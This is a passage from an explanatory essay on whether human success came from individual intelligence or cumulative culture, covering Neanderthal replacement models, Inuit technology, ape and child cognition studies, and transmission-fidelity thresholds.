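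Researchers also disagree about how hominins would have competed with predators for meat. Faurby and colleagues think hominins first scavenged and drove predators off their kills, perhaps with thorny branches, and hunted only later. In the University of Gothenburg's *Human caused biodiversity decline started millions of years ago*, Faurby suggests that such theft may be why leopards now drag their prey into trees. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* disputes the theft but accepts the link with brain growth, arguing that hominins hunted small and medium-sized animals themselves. *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo* likewise concludes that by 1.84 million years ago hominins were reaching carcasses that still had plenty of flesh.

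On either account, hominins could have displaced sabre-toothed cats just by taking some of their food, without being clever enough to kill them. Hominins also ate plants, so they could live at higher densities than animals that eat only meat. Faurby and colleagues compare them to the American black bear, which gets most of its calories from plants yet is the most important mammalian predator in some regions. A modest gain in intelligence might have worked in this way, with hominins' numbers and diet helping them displace other predators.

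### The disappearance of the giants

The extinctions of the last 50,000 years were much larger. Australia and the Americas lost roughly 70 to 90 percent of their genera of animals heavier than 44 kilograms, while Africa lost about a fifth. These large animals had survived earlier ice ages, and they disappeared at different times on different continents, often following the arrival of people. Some researchers still attribute many of the losses to climate. In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) modelled mammal extinctions over the last 126,000 years. Human population size predicted the extinctions with 96 percent accuracy, whereas climate did no better than chance.

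Brain volume can't have driven this wave of displacement, because it hardly changed during those years. The number of people, where they lived and what they carried did change. Intelligence was still necessary, since people needed boats to reach Australia and sewn clothing to cross Siberia. But they had been intelligent enough to invent both long before they did.

Africa's lighter losses have two common explanations. African animals may have learned or evolved to avoid hominins as these slowly became more dangerous, whereas Australian and American animals first met humans who were already skilled hunters. Alternatively, the most vulnerable African species may already have gone extinct, as Faurby's work would suggest. In both explanations, losses depend on how suddenly a capable hunter arrives as well as on how capable it is.

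### The cerebral Rubicon

In 1948 the anatomist Arthur Keith proposed that a fossil belonged to the genus *Homo* only if its brain exceeded 750 cubic centimetres, a threshold that became known as the cerebral Rubicon. He chose a figure about midway between the largest gorilla brain he knew of, around 650 cubic centimetres, and the smallest brain he accepted for a healthy living person, around 855. He had no evidence that anything in particular changed at that size.

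Keith's minimum brain size of 750 cubic centimetres for humans stood for sixteen years. In 1964 Louis Leakey, Phillip Tobias and John Napier named a new species, *Homo habilis*, from fossils found near stone tools at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. They estimated its brain at only about 680 cubic centimetres, so they lowered the minimum to 600. In 2015 Fred Spoor and colleagues digitally rebuilt the skull used for that estimate and got 729 to 824, so it may have met Keith's standard. Other skulls that many researchers assign to the species held little more than 500.

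Two later discoveries made any such line hard to defend. *Homo floresiensis*, described from the Indonesian island of Flores in 2004, had a brain of about 420 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's. It lived until about 60,000 years ago and left stone tools beside the butchered bones of *Stegodon*, a small relative of the elephant. *Homo naledi*, described from a South African cave in 2015, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres and lived between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago. Its feet, wrists and teeth resemble ours in many ways. Its discoverers have argued that it buried its dead, but many other archaeologists dispute this. Key notes that nobody has yet found tools associated with it.

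These species show that a hominin could make tools with an ape-sized brain, and that small-brained hominins could persist long after larger-brained ones had evolved. *Homo naledi* shared southern Africa with much larger-brained relatives, so whatever advantage a large brain gave those relatives, it did not quickly eliminate smaller-brained species.

Flores also offers some support for the idea of a jump. Small-brained toolmakers lived on the island alongside *Stegodon* for about a million years. *Stegodon* vanished about 50,000 years ago, near the time when modern humans probably arrived, though the island's climate had also become drier. Modern humans had brains three times as large as the toolmakers', and if they caused the extinction, they did so within a short period. But they also had better weapons and a large population on the mainland, so the case can't isolate the effect of brain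 size.

### Tools too complex for one inventor

Stone tools record problem-solving more directly than skulls do. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used them to date the beginning of cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. They counted the steps needed to make each kind of tool. To estimate how complex a tool could get without help from earlier generations, they looked at tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which untrained people tried to flake stone, and flaking at random. These tools took between one and six steps.

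Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that hominin tools took one to six steps to make until 1.8 million years ago, and four to seven between then and 600,000 years ago. After that, the range widened rapidly to between five and eighteen. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* adds that Neanderthals made tools in nine to thirteen steps, and that some of these tools were more complex than those our own species was making at about the same time.

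This change in toolmaking looks more like a threshold than anything in the record of brains or extinctions. The line is meaningful because a lone beginner is unlikely to invent a tool above it, and progress sped up once hominins had crossed it. But they crossed it through collective intelligence. Someone could arrive at an eighteen-step tool by learning seventeen steps from others and adding one, without having to devise the whole sequence.

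The date is less certain than the pattern. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures might have reached the same stage earlier but rotted away. Other ways of measuring the record also give different dates for the turning points. *What the eastern African stone tool evidence tells us about Plio-Pleistocene hominin* (2026) classifies East African finds by stoneworking method and places the two major changes at about 3.4 and 1.9 million years ago. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d’Errico (2025) worked out what kind of teaching would have passed on each of 103 Stone Age practices. They think hominins were openly explaining things to each other by 600,000 years ago, perhaps with both words and gestures, but they put the tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years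 ago.

Hominins were passing on skills before any of the later dates. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gaps between dated African sites of the earliest widespread toolmaking tradition long enough to suggest that hominins forgot toolmaking and had to reinvent it. Hominins therefore seem to have passed on a simple skill for well over a million years before they began to build much on it.

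As far as anyone can tell, hominins' impact on other species did not rise as their technology grew more complex. Hominins were using fire 600,000 years ago, almost 590,000 years before farming began, and would soon be fixing stone blades to handles. There is no known burst of extinctions from that time.

### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals are the best test of whether brain size decided who displaced whom, because their brains were at least as large as ours. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years, hunted large animals and controlled fire. They had vanished from most of their range by about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of the main arrival of modern humans. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* describes a last group surviving in southern Iberia until perhaps 36,000 years ago.

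Many researchers explain this by arguing that the newcomers were superior in some way. *Living on the edge* lists common explanations, such as better technical skills, greater cognitive ability, a broader diet and wider social networks, but notes that some prehistorians doubt the first modern humans in Europe had these advantages. There is little direct evidence for a cognitive gap. In 2022 a team in Dresden reported that the modern human version of the gene *TKTL1* leads to more neurons in developing brain tissue than the Neanderthal version. Other geneticists replied that a few living people carry the older version, with no known ill effects.

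Modern humans might have displaced Neanderthals through a difference in culture, without any difference in ability. In 2016, William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki modeled this with the standard equations for two competing species, in which each grows more slowly as its own numbers and its rival's numbers rise. They then let each species' level of culture affect how many people the land could support, and let population size affect culture in turn. In the model, a small group of modern humans could eliminate a larger Neanderthal population if the group started with enough people and a large enough cultural lead. This is a mathematical version of the compensation claim, with culture in place of intelligence, and it contains a threshold. But nobody can measure the cultural lead that modern humans had, so the model shows only that such a lead could have been enough.

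Feldman then co-wrote the best-known case for the opposite assumption, that neither species had any advantage. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) models Europe as a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at first, and assumes that the two species do not interbreed. Every so often a band dies out, and a copy of another band, picked at random, takes over its territory. Occasionally the replacement comes from Africa, where everyone is a modern human.

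Suppose there are 100 bands of 50 people. When one modern band gains a foothold, the chance that its descendants eventually hold every territory is 1 in 100. But new modern bands keep arriving, each bringing another chance, and Neanderthals never return once they have gone, so modern humans always win in the end. Kolodny and Feldman checked whether this would take about as long as the two species really overlapped, which they assumed was 12,000 years. With these numbers, chance is too slow only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. If bands migrate in both directions, modern humans are less certain to win, but they remain very likely to if Africa held many more people than Europe.

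If modern bands were 5 percent more likely than Neanderthal ones to fill any given vacancy, each new band's chance of eventually taking over would be about 5 percent under a standard formula for this kind of process, compared with 1 percent with no advantage. A slight advantage would thus have made replacement much quicker without changing who won, though about 95 percent of the incoming bands would still have failed.

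Neanderthals might have died out even without modern humans. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated isolated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years. They included inbreeding, random swings in births and deaths, and Allee effects, which are problems small populations face, such as difficulty finding mates. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population, but all three factors together could eliminate populations of every size they tried. However, they also point out that Neanderthals had probably lived in small populations for some 400,000 years. These factors alone therefore don't explain why Neanderthals disappeared just as modern humans arrived.

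There is good evidence that Neanderthals were few and inbred. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* connects bone abnormalities in one group with inbreeding. In 2024 Liming Li and colleagues used traces of modern human DNA in Neanderthal genomes to lower the estimate of their breeding population from about 3,400 to 2,400. The same year, Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described a late Neanderthal from southern France whose lineage had apparently not mixed with other Neanderthals for 50,000 years, even though some lived only a couple of weeks' walk away.

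Climate may have weakened the Neanderthals, but it is a poor explanation by itself. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) finds that their numbers fell while the territory that suited them held steady or grew. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) mapped the conditions in which Neanderthals and modern humans lived and found that the two used similar niches. Under Hardin's principle, one of two species in that situation must eventually disappear. A later study, *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity*, found that they overlapped longest where the land supported the most small and medium-sized herbivores. Where food was scarcer, Neanderthals disappeared before modern humans arrived or soon after. This pattern suggests competition, though it doesn't show what gave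 modern humans the advantage.

Neanderthals also did not disappear entirely, since most people outside Africa get about 1 to 2 percent of their DNA from them. Two genetic studies in 2024 dated most of this interbreeding to between roughly 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) explains the disappearance entirely by absorption. If small groups of modern humans kept arriving and everyone interbred freely, Neanderthal ancestry would have dwindled to a trace within 10,000 to 30,000 years, again without either side having an advantage. But the genomes of late Neanderthals fit this model badly. Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues sequenced five in 2018 and found no sign of recent modern human ancestry, although such ancestry should have been common if modern humans were gradually diluting the population. Most children of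 mixed parentage may have grown up in modern human groups.

In all these models, modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being more intelligent, though they may have been. But the history of earlier encounters makes a decisive lead in raw ability look unlikely. Modern humans were living in the Levant 120,000 years ago, yet Neanderthals occupied the region long afterwards. One of the oldest known groups of modern humans in Europe, which lived in what are now Germany and the Czech Republic about 45,000 years ago, has no living descendants. If modern humans crossed some threshold that let them replace Neanderthals, they crossed it tens of thousands of years after their brains had reached full size.

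## Was it individual intelligence or accumulated culture?

Human brains reached their modern size long before anyone farmed, so brain size alone can't explain human success. Researchers disagree about what else explains it. Some emphasise how individuals reason, along with the language and cooperation that make reasoning more useful. Others emphasise the culture people inherit from earlier generations, most of which no one could have worked out alone. If the second group is right, it may be a mistake to look for a threshold in individual intelligence.

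### The cognitive niche

In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans live in a "cognitive niche", an idea the psychologist Steven Pinker develops in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). Almost all food except fruit is part of another organism, and organisms evolve defences against being eaten. Plants make poisons, and animals have speed, armour or stealth. The animals that eat them evolve sharper teeth or livers that break down poison better, and the contest continues for thousands of generations. But a person can think of a trap, or a way to soak the poison out of a root, within a single lifetime. The plants and animals being eaten can respond only by evolving, which is far too slow to keep up.

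Pinker illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a kind of insect cloud found nowhere else. They burned crust from old termite nests at the entrance because it smokes heavily, then sealed the other entrances where smoke came out. When several holes turned up nothing, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. His companions put their ears to the ground, dug where they heard the knot, and found the armadillo at once. Pinker notes that the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest on the spot.

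Pinker thinks language and cooperation contributed alongside reasoning. Language lets one person's discovery spread, and knowledge is unusually good to trade because someone who teaches a neighbour to fish can still fish. That gives people a reason to cooperate, and cooperation gives them more reason to talk. Pinker expects reasoning, language and cooperation to have evolved together gradually, each making the others more valuable, in an ancestor that already had free hands, lived in groups and ate some meat. In his theory, individual intelligence is a main cause but did not have to increase suddenly.

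### The cultural niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but deny that anyone is smart enough to invent what people need to survive in even one habitat. As an example, they ask the reader to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C.

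The Central Inuit who lived there made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. There were no trees to burn, so they carved lamps from soapstone and fuelled them with seal fat. In winter a hunter would cover a seal's breathing hole with snow, leaving a small gap with a bit of down over it, and stand motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

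The bows are perhaps the best example. The Inuit had mostly driftwood, and a short spruce bow is liable to snap when an archer draws it hard. Bending a bow stretches the side facing away from the archer and squeezes the other, and wood resists squeezing better than stretching. The Inuit therefore lashed a web of sinew, which is strong under tension, along the side that stretches. Other peoples glued sinew to their bows, but the Inuit probably had no glue that would work in the cold and damp.

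Both theories allow for reasoning and for learning from others, but they disagree about whether techniques depend on people understanding them. On the cognitive account, as Boyd and colleagues describe it, techniques work because somebody understood why they would, and others then learned the reasons. The cultural account is that techniques can improve over generations even if nobody understands them.

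People follow some useful customs without knowing what the customs do. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant and nursing women from eating several kinds of fish that can contain dangerous toxins, but women in the same community give quite different reasons for the taboos. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) cites Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious illness over the years. Someone who tried skipping the last steps would save a lot of work and notice no difference, but would slowly poison the family, so a little independent reasoning here is worse than following the custom without understanding it.

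*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews laboratory experiments in which chains of participants pass on an artefact or a solution, and similarly reports that performance can improve without accurate understanding of the cause. In one experiment, which Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2019, students took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. The wheels got faster from one student to the next, but the later students understood them no better than the first.

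That proves such improvement is possible, but not that most technology arose that way. A wheel with a few movable weights has few possible designs, so trial and error can improve it a lot. When Jacob Harris, Boyd and others questioned Hadza bowmakers in Tanzania about their bows, they found that the men understood only some of the mechanics. Such partial understanding is probably typical.

### Why copying isn't enough

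Boyd and colleagues point out that learning from others doesn't make a population more successful in the long run if all it does is save people the trouble of rediscovering things. Suppose that using the right technique brings a benefit of 10 units and working it out takes 3 units of effort, so a person who works it out gains 7. A copier avoids that effort. While copiers are rare, nearly all of them copy someone who has just worked out the technique, so they gain almost 10 and become more common. But then they increasingly copy other copiers, whose technique may be out of date because the climate or the game has changed. Copying keeps spreading until the copied technique is right only 70 percent of the time. At that point copiers also gain 7 on average, and the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

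Culture can only do better than this if it helps people create useful knowledge as well as share it. Boyd and colleagues suggest several ways it might. People can trust their own judgement when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't. They can start from a decent bow and improve it slightly, which is much easier than designing one from scratch. They can also copy different parts of a technique from different successful people, and so arrive at a new combination.

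The history of the Greenland kayak keel involves most of these. When firearms reached West Greenland, hunters couldn't use them from kayaks, because the boat veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer began looking for a solution. He tried trailing a line behind the boat, which failed. He then tried a half-submerged wooden plate, like the rudder of a European ship, but it was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway. They were embarrassed by how crude their rudders were and hid them below the waterline, where the rudders turned out to keep the kayak steady. Other hunters refined the design over the next fifty years.

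Boyd and colleagues present this as a case of copying and luck, and the decisive step was an accident. But Reimer had identified the problem, thought about what might solve it, and borrowed an idea from a very different kind of boat, so the story could also support Pinker's view.

### What killed Franklin's men?

The best-known evidence for the cultural niche is the loss of Sir John Franklin's expedition. Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed from Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, with two ships, a select crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in 1846, and the survivors eventually abandoned them and set out on foot. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet the island's main harbour is called Uqsuqtuuq, which means "lots of fat", and, as Boyd notes in *Culture*, Inuit had been raising children in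 the region for at least 700 years.

Boyd and colleagues argue that the sailors had the same natural intelligence as the Inuit and two years to use it, so intelligence alone can't be enough. They contrast Franklin with the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island from 1903. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit and learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs. His crew survived and completed the passage.

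The comparison is imperfect. Amundsen had six companions, whereas 105 of Franklin's men were still alive when they left the ships in 1848. The Netsilik lived in small groups spread over a huge area because game was scarce, and a hundred expert hunters arriving together might also have gone hungry. Franklin's men also had stores on board and spent those two years waiting for the ice to release them, not learning to live off the land. By the time they needed to hunt to survive, many of them were probably already ill.

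Even a fair version of the experiment would answer only part of the question. If about 200 adults lived in the area at any one time, they accumulated 140,000 person-years of experience over 700 years. Franklin's crew accumulated about 260 in two years. The Inuit would have known vastly more even if they had learned everything by careful reasoning. A modern engineer stranded without tools couldn't build a jet engine in two years, but that hardly shows that engineers invented it without reasoning. The expedition is good evidence that a group of capable adults can't quickly improvise a way of life, but it is little evidence of how people developed the Inuit way of life.

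*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* calls stories of this kind "motivational narratives", using the example of Robert Burke's disastrous expedition across Australia in 1860. The term seems about right. The stories make the theory plausible, but nobody chose the cases at random or kept the other conditions equal.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide a better test because they were experienced locals. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the group had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and none of the three-pronged fishing spears that other Inuit used. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char that filled the local streams. They remembered that these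 tools had existed but couldn't make them. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

These people had grown up in the Arctic, badly needed the tools, knew roughly what they looked like and had forty years to reinvent them. There were at most a couple of hundred of them, and wood was scarce, so their failure doesn't show that a larger group would have failed too. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply reason out whatever they need to live in their environment. Archaeologists have described a similar loss of tools in Tasmania, which is more relevant to how many people it takes to sustain a culture.

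### Toddlers against apes

If humans owe their success to culture, they might be better than apes mainly at learning from others, whereas if they owe it to general intelligence, they should be better at everything. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children that young because schooling would confuse the comparison.

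Physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. Social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a gesture and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. The table gives each group's average share of correct responses, with three individual tasks below the overall scores.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
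|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Locating a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were far better with the stick. On social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape. A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, so the tie on physical tasks is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger brain improves every ability equally.

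An obvious objection to the 2007 study is that it didn't compare adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. In 2014 Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. Two-year-olds again did about as well as the apes on physical tasks, but four-year-olds had pulled ahead, while apes of that age had hardly improved. The 2007 tie therefore seems specific to one stage of childhood. The children's later gains fit either theory, because between the ages of two and four their brains mature while people also talk to them, show them things and correct them. Comparing adults would make the two explanations even harder to separate, since every adult human has had decades of culture.

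The scoring also made the species look more alike on the physical tasks than on the social ones. An animal could pass about 90 percent of the physical tasks by guessing, but only a third of the social ones, and lucky guesses make real differences look smaller. Human experimenters also gave all the tests, so the apes had to learn from another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant effect of using human partners.

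They also raise a difficulty for their own theory. The children did better than the apes on the three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. Perhaps humans are distinguished by a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to Pinker's view. The results count against a uniform advantage in intelligence, but they can't rule out an advantage in one kind of reasoning that is very useful for both culture and invention.

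### Bees and chimpanzees that learned what they could not invent

Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there were no convincing examples of other animals building up complex behaviour that individuals couldn't learn alone. Two experiments in 2024 challenged part of that claim.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a puzzle box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one to reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers then trained some bees as demonstrators, which took about two days per bee and required a temporary reward under the blue tab. Fifteen untrained bees foraged alongside a demonstrator for at most about 13 hours, and five of them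 learned to open the box.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, did something similar with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. For three months the machine stood in each of two enclosures with about 75 balls around it. Each group managed to break the lid off once and eat the peanuts, so they were clearly interested, but nobody worked the drawer. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Within two months, 14 other chimpanzees had learned the trick, and all of them had watched it succeed at least nine times first.

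Bees and chimpanzees, like humans, can therefore learn from others what they fail to discover for themselves. But in both experiments the original idea came from people, who designed the puzzles and trained the first animals, and neither species then built on the skill. The experiments show one ingredient of cumulative culture, and that ingredient is apparently much less rare than researchers thought. The animals' failure to invent the skill in the time allowed also doesn't prove that they never could, and Bridges and colleagues concede that one bee in a million might manage it. van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether their chimpanzees copied the actions themselves or only learned which objects and places mattered.

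Newer fieldwork suggests that wild apes also learn a good deal from each other. *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on tool use and neglected everyday skills. An adult chimpanzee may eat several hundred foods, each in its own way, and young ones may learn many of these techniques by watching. *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* (2026) reports that chimpanzees in Senegal hand over tools and fruit, which helps others learn to use tools.

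### Why does human culture keep going?

If other animals have culture too, having culture can't by itself explain why only humans build kayaks. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is special to humans, so neither is likely to explain human dominance. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, starts her colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus. Ants have done this for millions of years, and their fungus is now genetically different from its wild relatives. Morgan and Feldman think human culture is special because it has no apparent limit.

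In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Thomas Morgan explains the idea with the example of making his sons' breakfast. He has to fetch the pots, measure and cook the ingredients, and serve the result, and each of these goals has its own sequence of steps. If animals can't easily imagine long sequences or goals within goals, that limits how far their cultures can accumulate. Human language has the same nested structure. Pinker estimates that a speaker with about ten choices for each word could form at least 10^20 sentences, even if no sentence were longer than twenty words.

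Not everyone agrees that animal cultures accumulate at all. *The transition from animal to human culture* holds that animal traditions spread and persist but generally don't improve or grow more complex. The disagreement is partly about how much change counts as accumulation, and both sides think only human culture has kept developing without an obvious end.

In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) gives a different reason for the lack of a limit, which is that people can start using new natural effects as well as improve techniques based on the ones they already use. Adjusting the length and thickness of a bow improves an existing technique, and progress slows down as the design approaches the best that bent wood can do. Gunpowder uses a new effect, which opens up a new set of designs to improve.

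Open-endedness is hard to test, though. Biologists have watched wild chimpanzees for less than seventy years, while the early stone tools that Paige and Perreault studied stayed simple for well over a million. An observer during that time could have concluded that our ancestors' culture had stopped developing. Stone tools alone can't show whether hominins later became able to think in longer sequences or their culture was open-ended all along and developed very slowly.

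### The genius and the average American

Grace makes the case for culture with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob can have drinks brought from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and almost any information he wants. Grace attributes most of his power to the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than to his own. Bob also benefits from coordination, since he can use banks and instant messages, while Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without any of this gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

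The example is convincing about differences between people. Alice is cleverer than Bob, and it does her almost no good. But both have human minds, so comparing them can't show how much a human mind matters. Testing that requires exposing another species to human culture, which people have tried. From 1966, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe among people who talked to her only in signs. She learned about 130 signs, which was remarkable, but a four-year-old child knows well over a thousand words and combines them into long sentences. Washoe could learn only a little of the human culture around her.

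The bumblebees had a similar limit on a much smaller scale. Some demonstrators opened the box in two separate pushes, and others squeezed through in a single movement. Five of the ten bees paired with a demonstrator that squeezed through learned to open the box, but none of the five paired with one that pushed twice did. The samples are tiny. Bridges and colleagues suggest that a bee can connect the first step with the reward only if the two come close together, in which case what bees can pass on would depend on what a single bee can learn.

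Most of the evidence therefore suggests that intelligence and culture worked together. Richerson and Boyd, two of the leading proponents of the cultural explanation, describe individual and social learning as complementary. Invention matters most when a new idea is rare, but copying becomes more important once people have several versions to choose from. Fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can produce things that no single genius could. Species with larger brains tend to do more of both kinds of learning, which suggests that the two rely on much the same abilities.

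Culture may also have made large brains possible. Large-brained mammals usually breed slowly, and beyond some brain size a species would have too few young to survive. Richerson and Boyd think humans got past that limit because tools, cooking and help with childcare let mothers feed children who needed so much food. The shortest gap between births is about half as long in humans as in other apes. *The origins of human cumulative culture* goes further and argues that advanced human cognition evolved because our ancestors already depended on cumulative culture, and only later contributed to it.

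There may still be a threshold, but it would be the minimum ability each learner needs before culture can build on itself, not the level of intelligence at which an individual outweighs all other factors. A slight improvement around that minimum could matter enormously. A mind well above it, like Alice's, would still achieve little until enough other people had lived and passed on what they learned. This would explain why people with brains like ours spent most of their history as foragers, few in number.

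## Can a threshold be stated exactly?

If culture builds on itself only when each learner is good enough at learning, it should be possible to calculate how good each must be. Arthur Keith's threshold for brain volume was arbitrary, but several researchers have since written models in which something changes when a quantity specified in the equations reaches a definite value.

### Keeping a skill alive

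If everyone who has a skill shows it to n learners, and each learner acquires it intact with probability p (the transmission fidelity), each holder leaves np new holders on average. With two learners and p = 0.4, np is 0.8, so 100 holders become 80 in the next generation and about 11 after ten generations. With p = 0.6, np is 1.2, and 100 holders become about 620 after ten generations, if enough people still lack the skill. The skill spreads if np is above 1 and dwindles if it is below, which is also the rule for whether an infection spreads.

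Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) proved a version of this rule in *One cultural parent makes no culture*. In their version, n is the number of randomly picked people each learner tries to learn from. If a share x of the older generation has the skill, one attempt fails with probability 1 − px, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − px)^n. The share of the next generation with the skill is therefore 1 − (1 − px)^n. While the skill is rare, this is almost exactly npx, so the skill spreads if np exceeds 1. Once it is common, many learners succeed more than once, which adds nothing, and the share settles at a steady level.

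If each learner copies only one person, such as a daughter learning from her mother, np is below 1 for any imperfect learner and the skill always dwindles. Enquist and colleagues looked for ways it could persist. People with the skill might live longer and so teach for longer, but even at p = 0.9 they would have to live 11 percent longer for the skill to persist at all, and 111 percent longer for nine tenths of the population to have it. Individual discovery could also make up the losses, but to keep the skill at nine tenths with p = 0.9, 47 percent of those who failed to learn it from others would have to work it out alone, and a skill that easy to discover would hardly depend on culture.

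A second teacher changes the result. The threshold for p is then 0.5, and with ten teachers it is 0.1. With two teachers, the share of the population that ends up with the skill is (2p − 1)/p², which is zero at p = 0.5, 8 percent at 0.51, 56 percent at 0.6 and 94 percent at 0.8. So the threshold is exact, but a population just above it differs very little from one just below.

The difference is sharper when measured by how long skills last. In any finite population, chance eventually eliminates every skill. Enquist and colleagues calculated how long this takes in groups of 30, 50 and 100 with two teachers per learner. Near the threshold, a small rise in p turned short-lived skills into "virtually immortal" ones, and the change was steeper in larger groups.

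A new skill can die out even above the threshold. If every holder has exactly two learners and p is 0.6, the inventor has a 16 percent chance of passing the skill to nobody, and the skill has a 44 percent chance of dying out at some point. Bad luck alone may explain why primatologists see many useful inventions but few new traditions.

Intelligence affects this threshold mainly through p, which also depends on other factors. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists influences on fidelity that include language and understanding what others are thinking, but also social tolerance, teaching, and simplified techniques that are easier to learn. The number of teachers depends mostly on how an animal lives. A sociable species can therefore keep a skill that a more intelligent but solitary species loses.

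Many animals are already above the threshold for some skills, but crossing np = 1 only keeps a skill in existence and does not improve it. Birdsong is among the most accurately copied animal traditions, with an error rate of 15 to 25 percent per generation after repeated lessons from several tutors. Songs still persist for generations, but this has given songbirds no power over other species.

### From keeping skills to building on them

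The psychologist Michael Tomasello has long argued that human culture accumulates like a ratchet, without slipping back, because people copy and teach so accurately. Enquist and colleagues proposed that accuracy has this effect because it makes skills last longer, which gives people more chances to improve them or combine them with others.

*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) tested this argument in a simulation. A group starts with two of ten possible simple skills. At each step it invents another simple skill, combines two skills into a new one, modifies a skill, or loses one, usually one of the less useful. These four events have fixed probabilities that add up to 1. The simulation has no individual learners, so the loss rate represents fidelity, on the assumption that accurately copied skills last longer.

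Over 5,000 steps, culture accumulated only in groups with a loss rate of 0.5 or less, and accumulation increased sharply when the rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Taken alone, the loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in how rich and complex a group's culture became. The combination rate explained 30 percent, and the invention rate had no significant effect.

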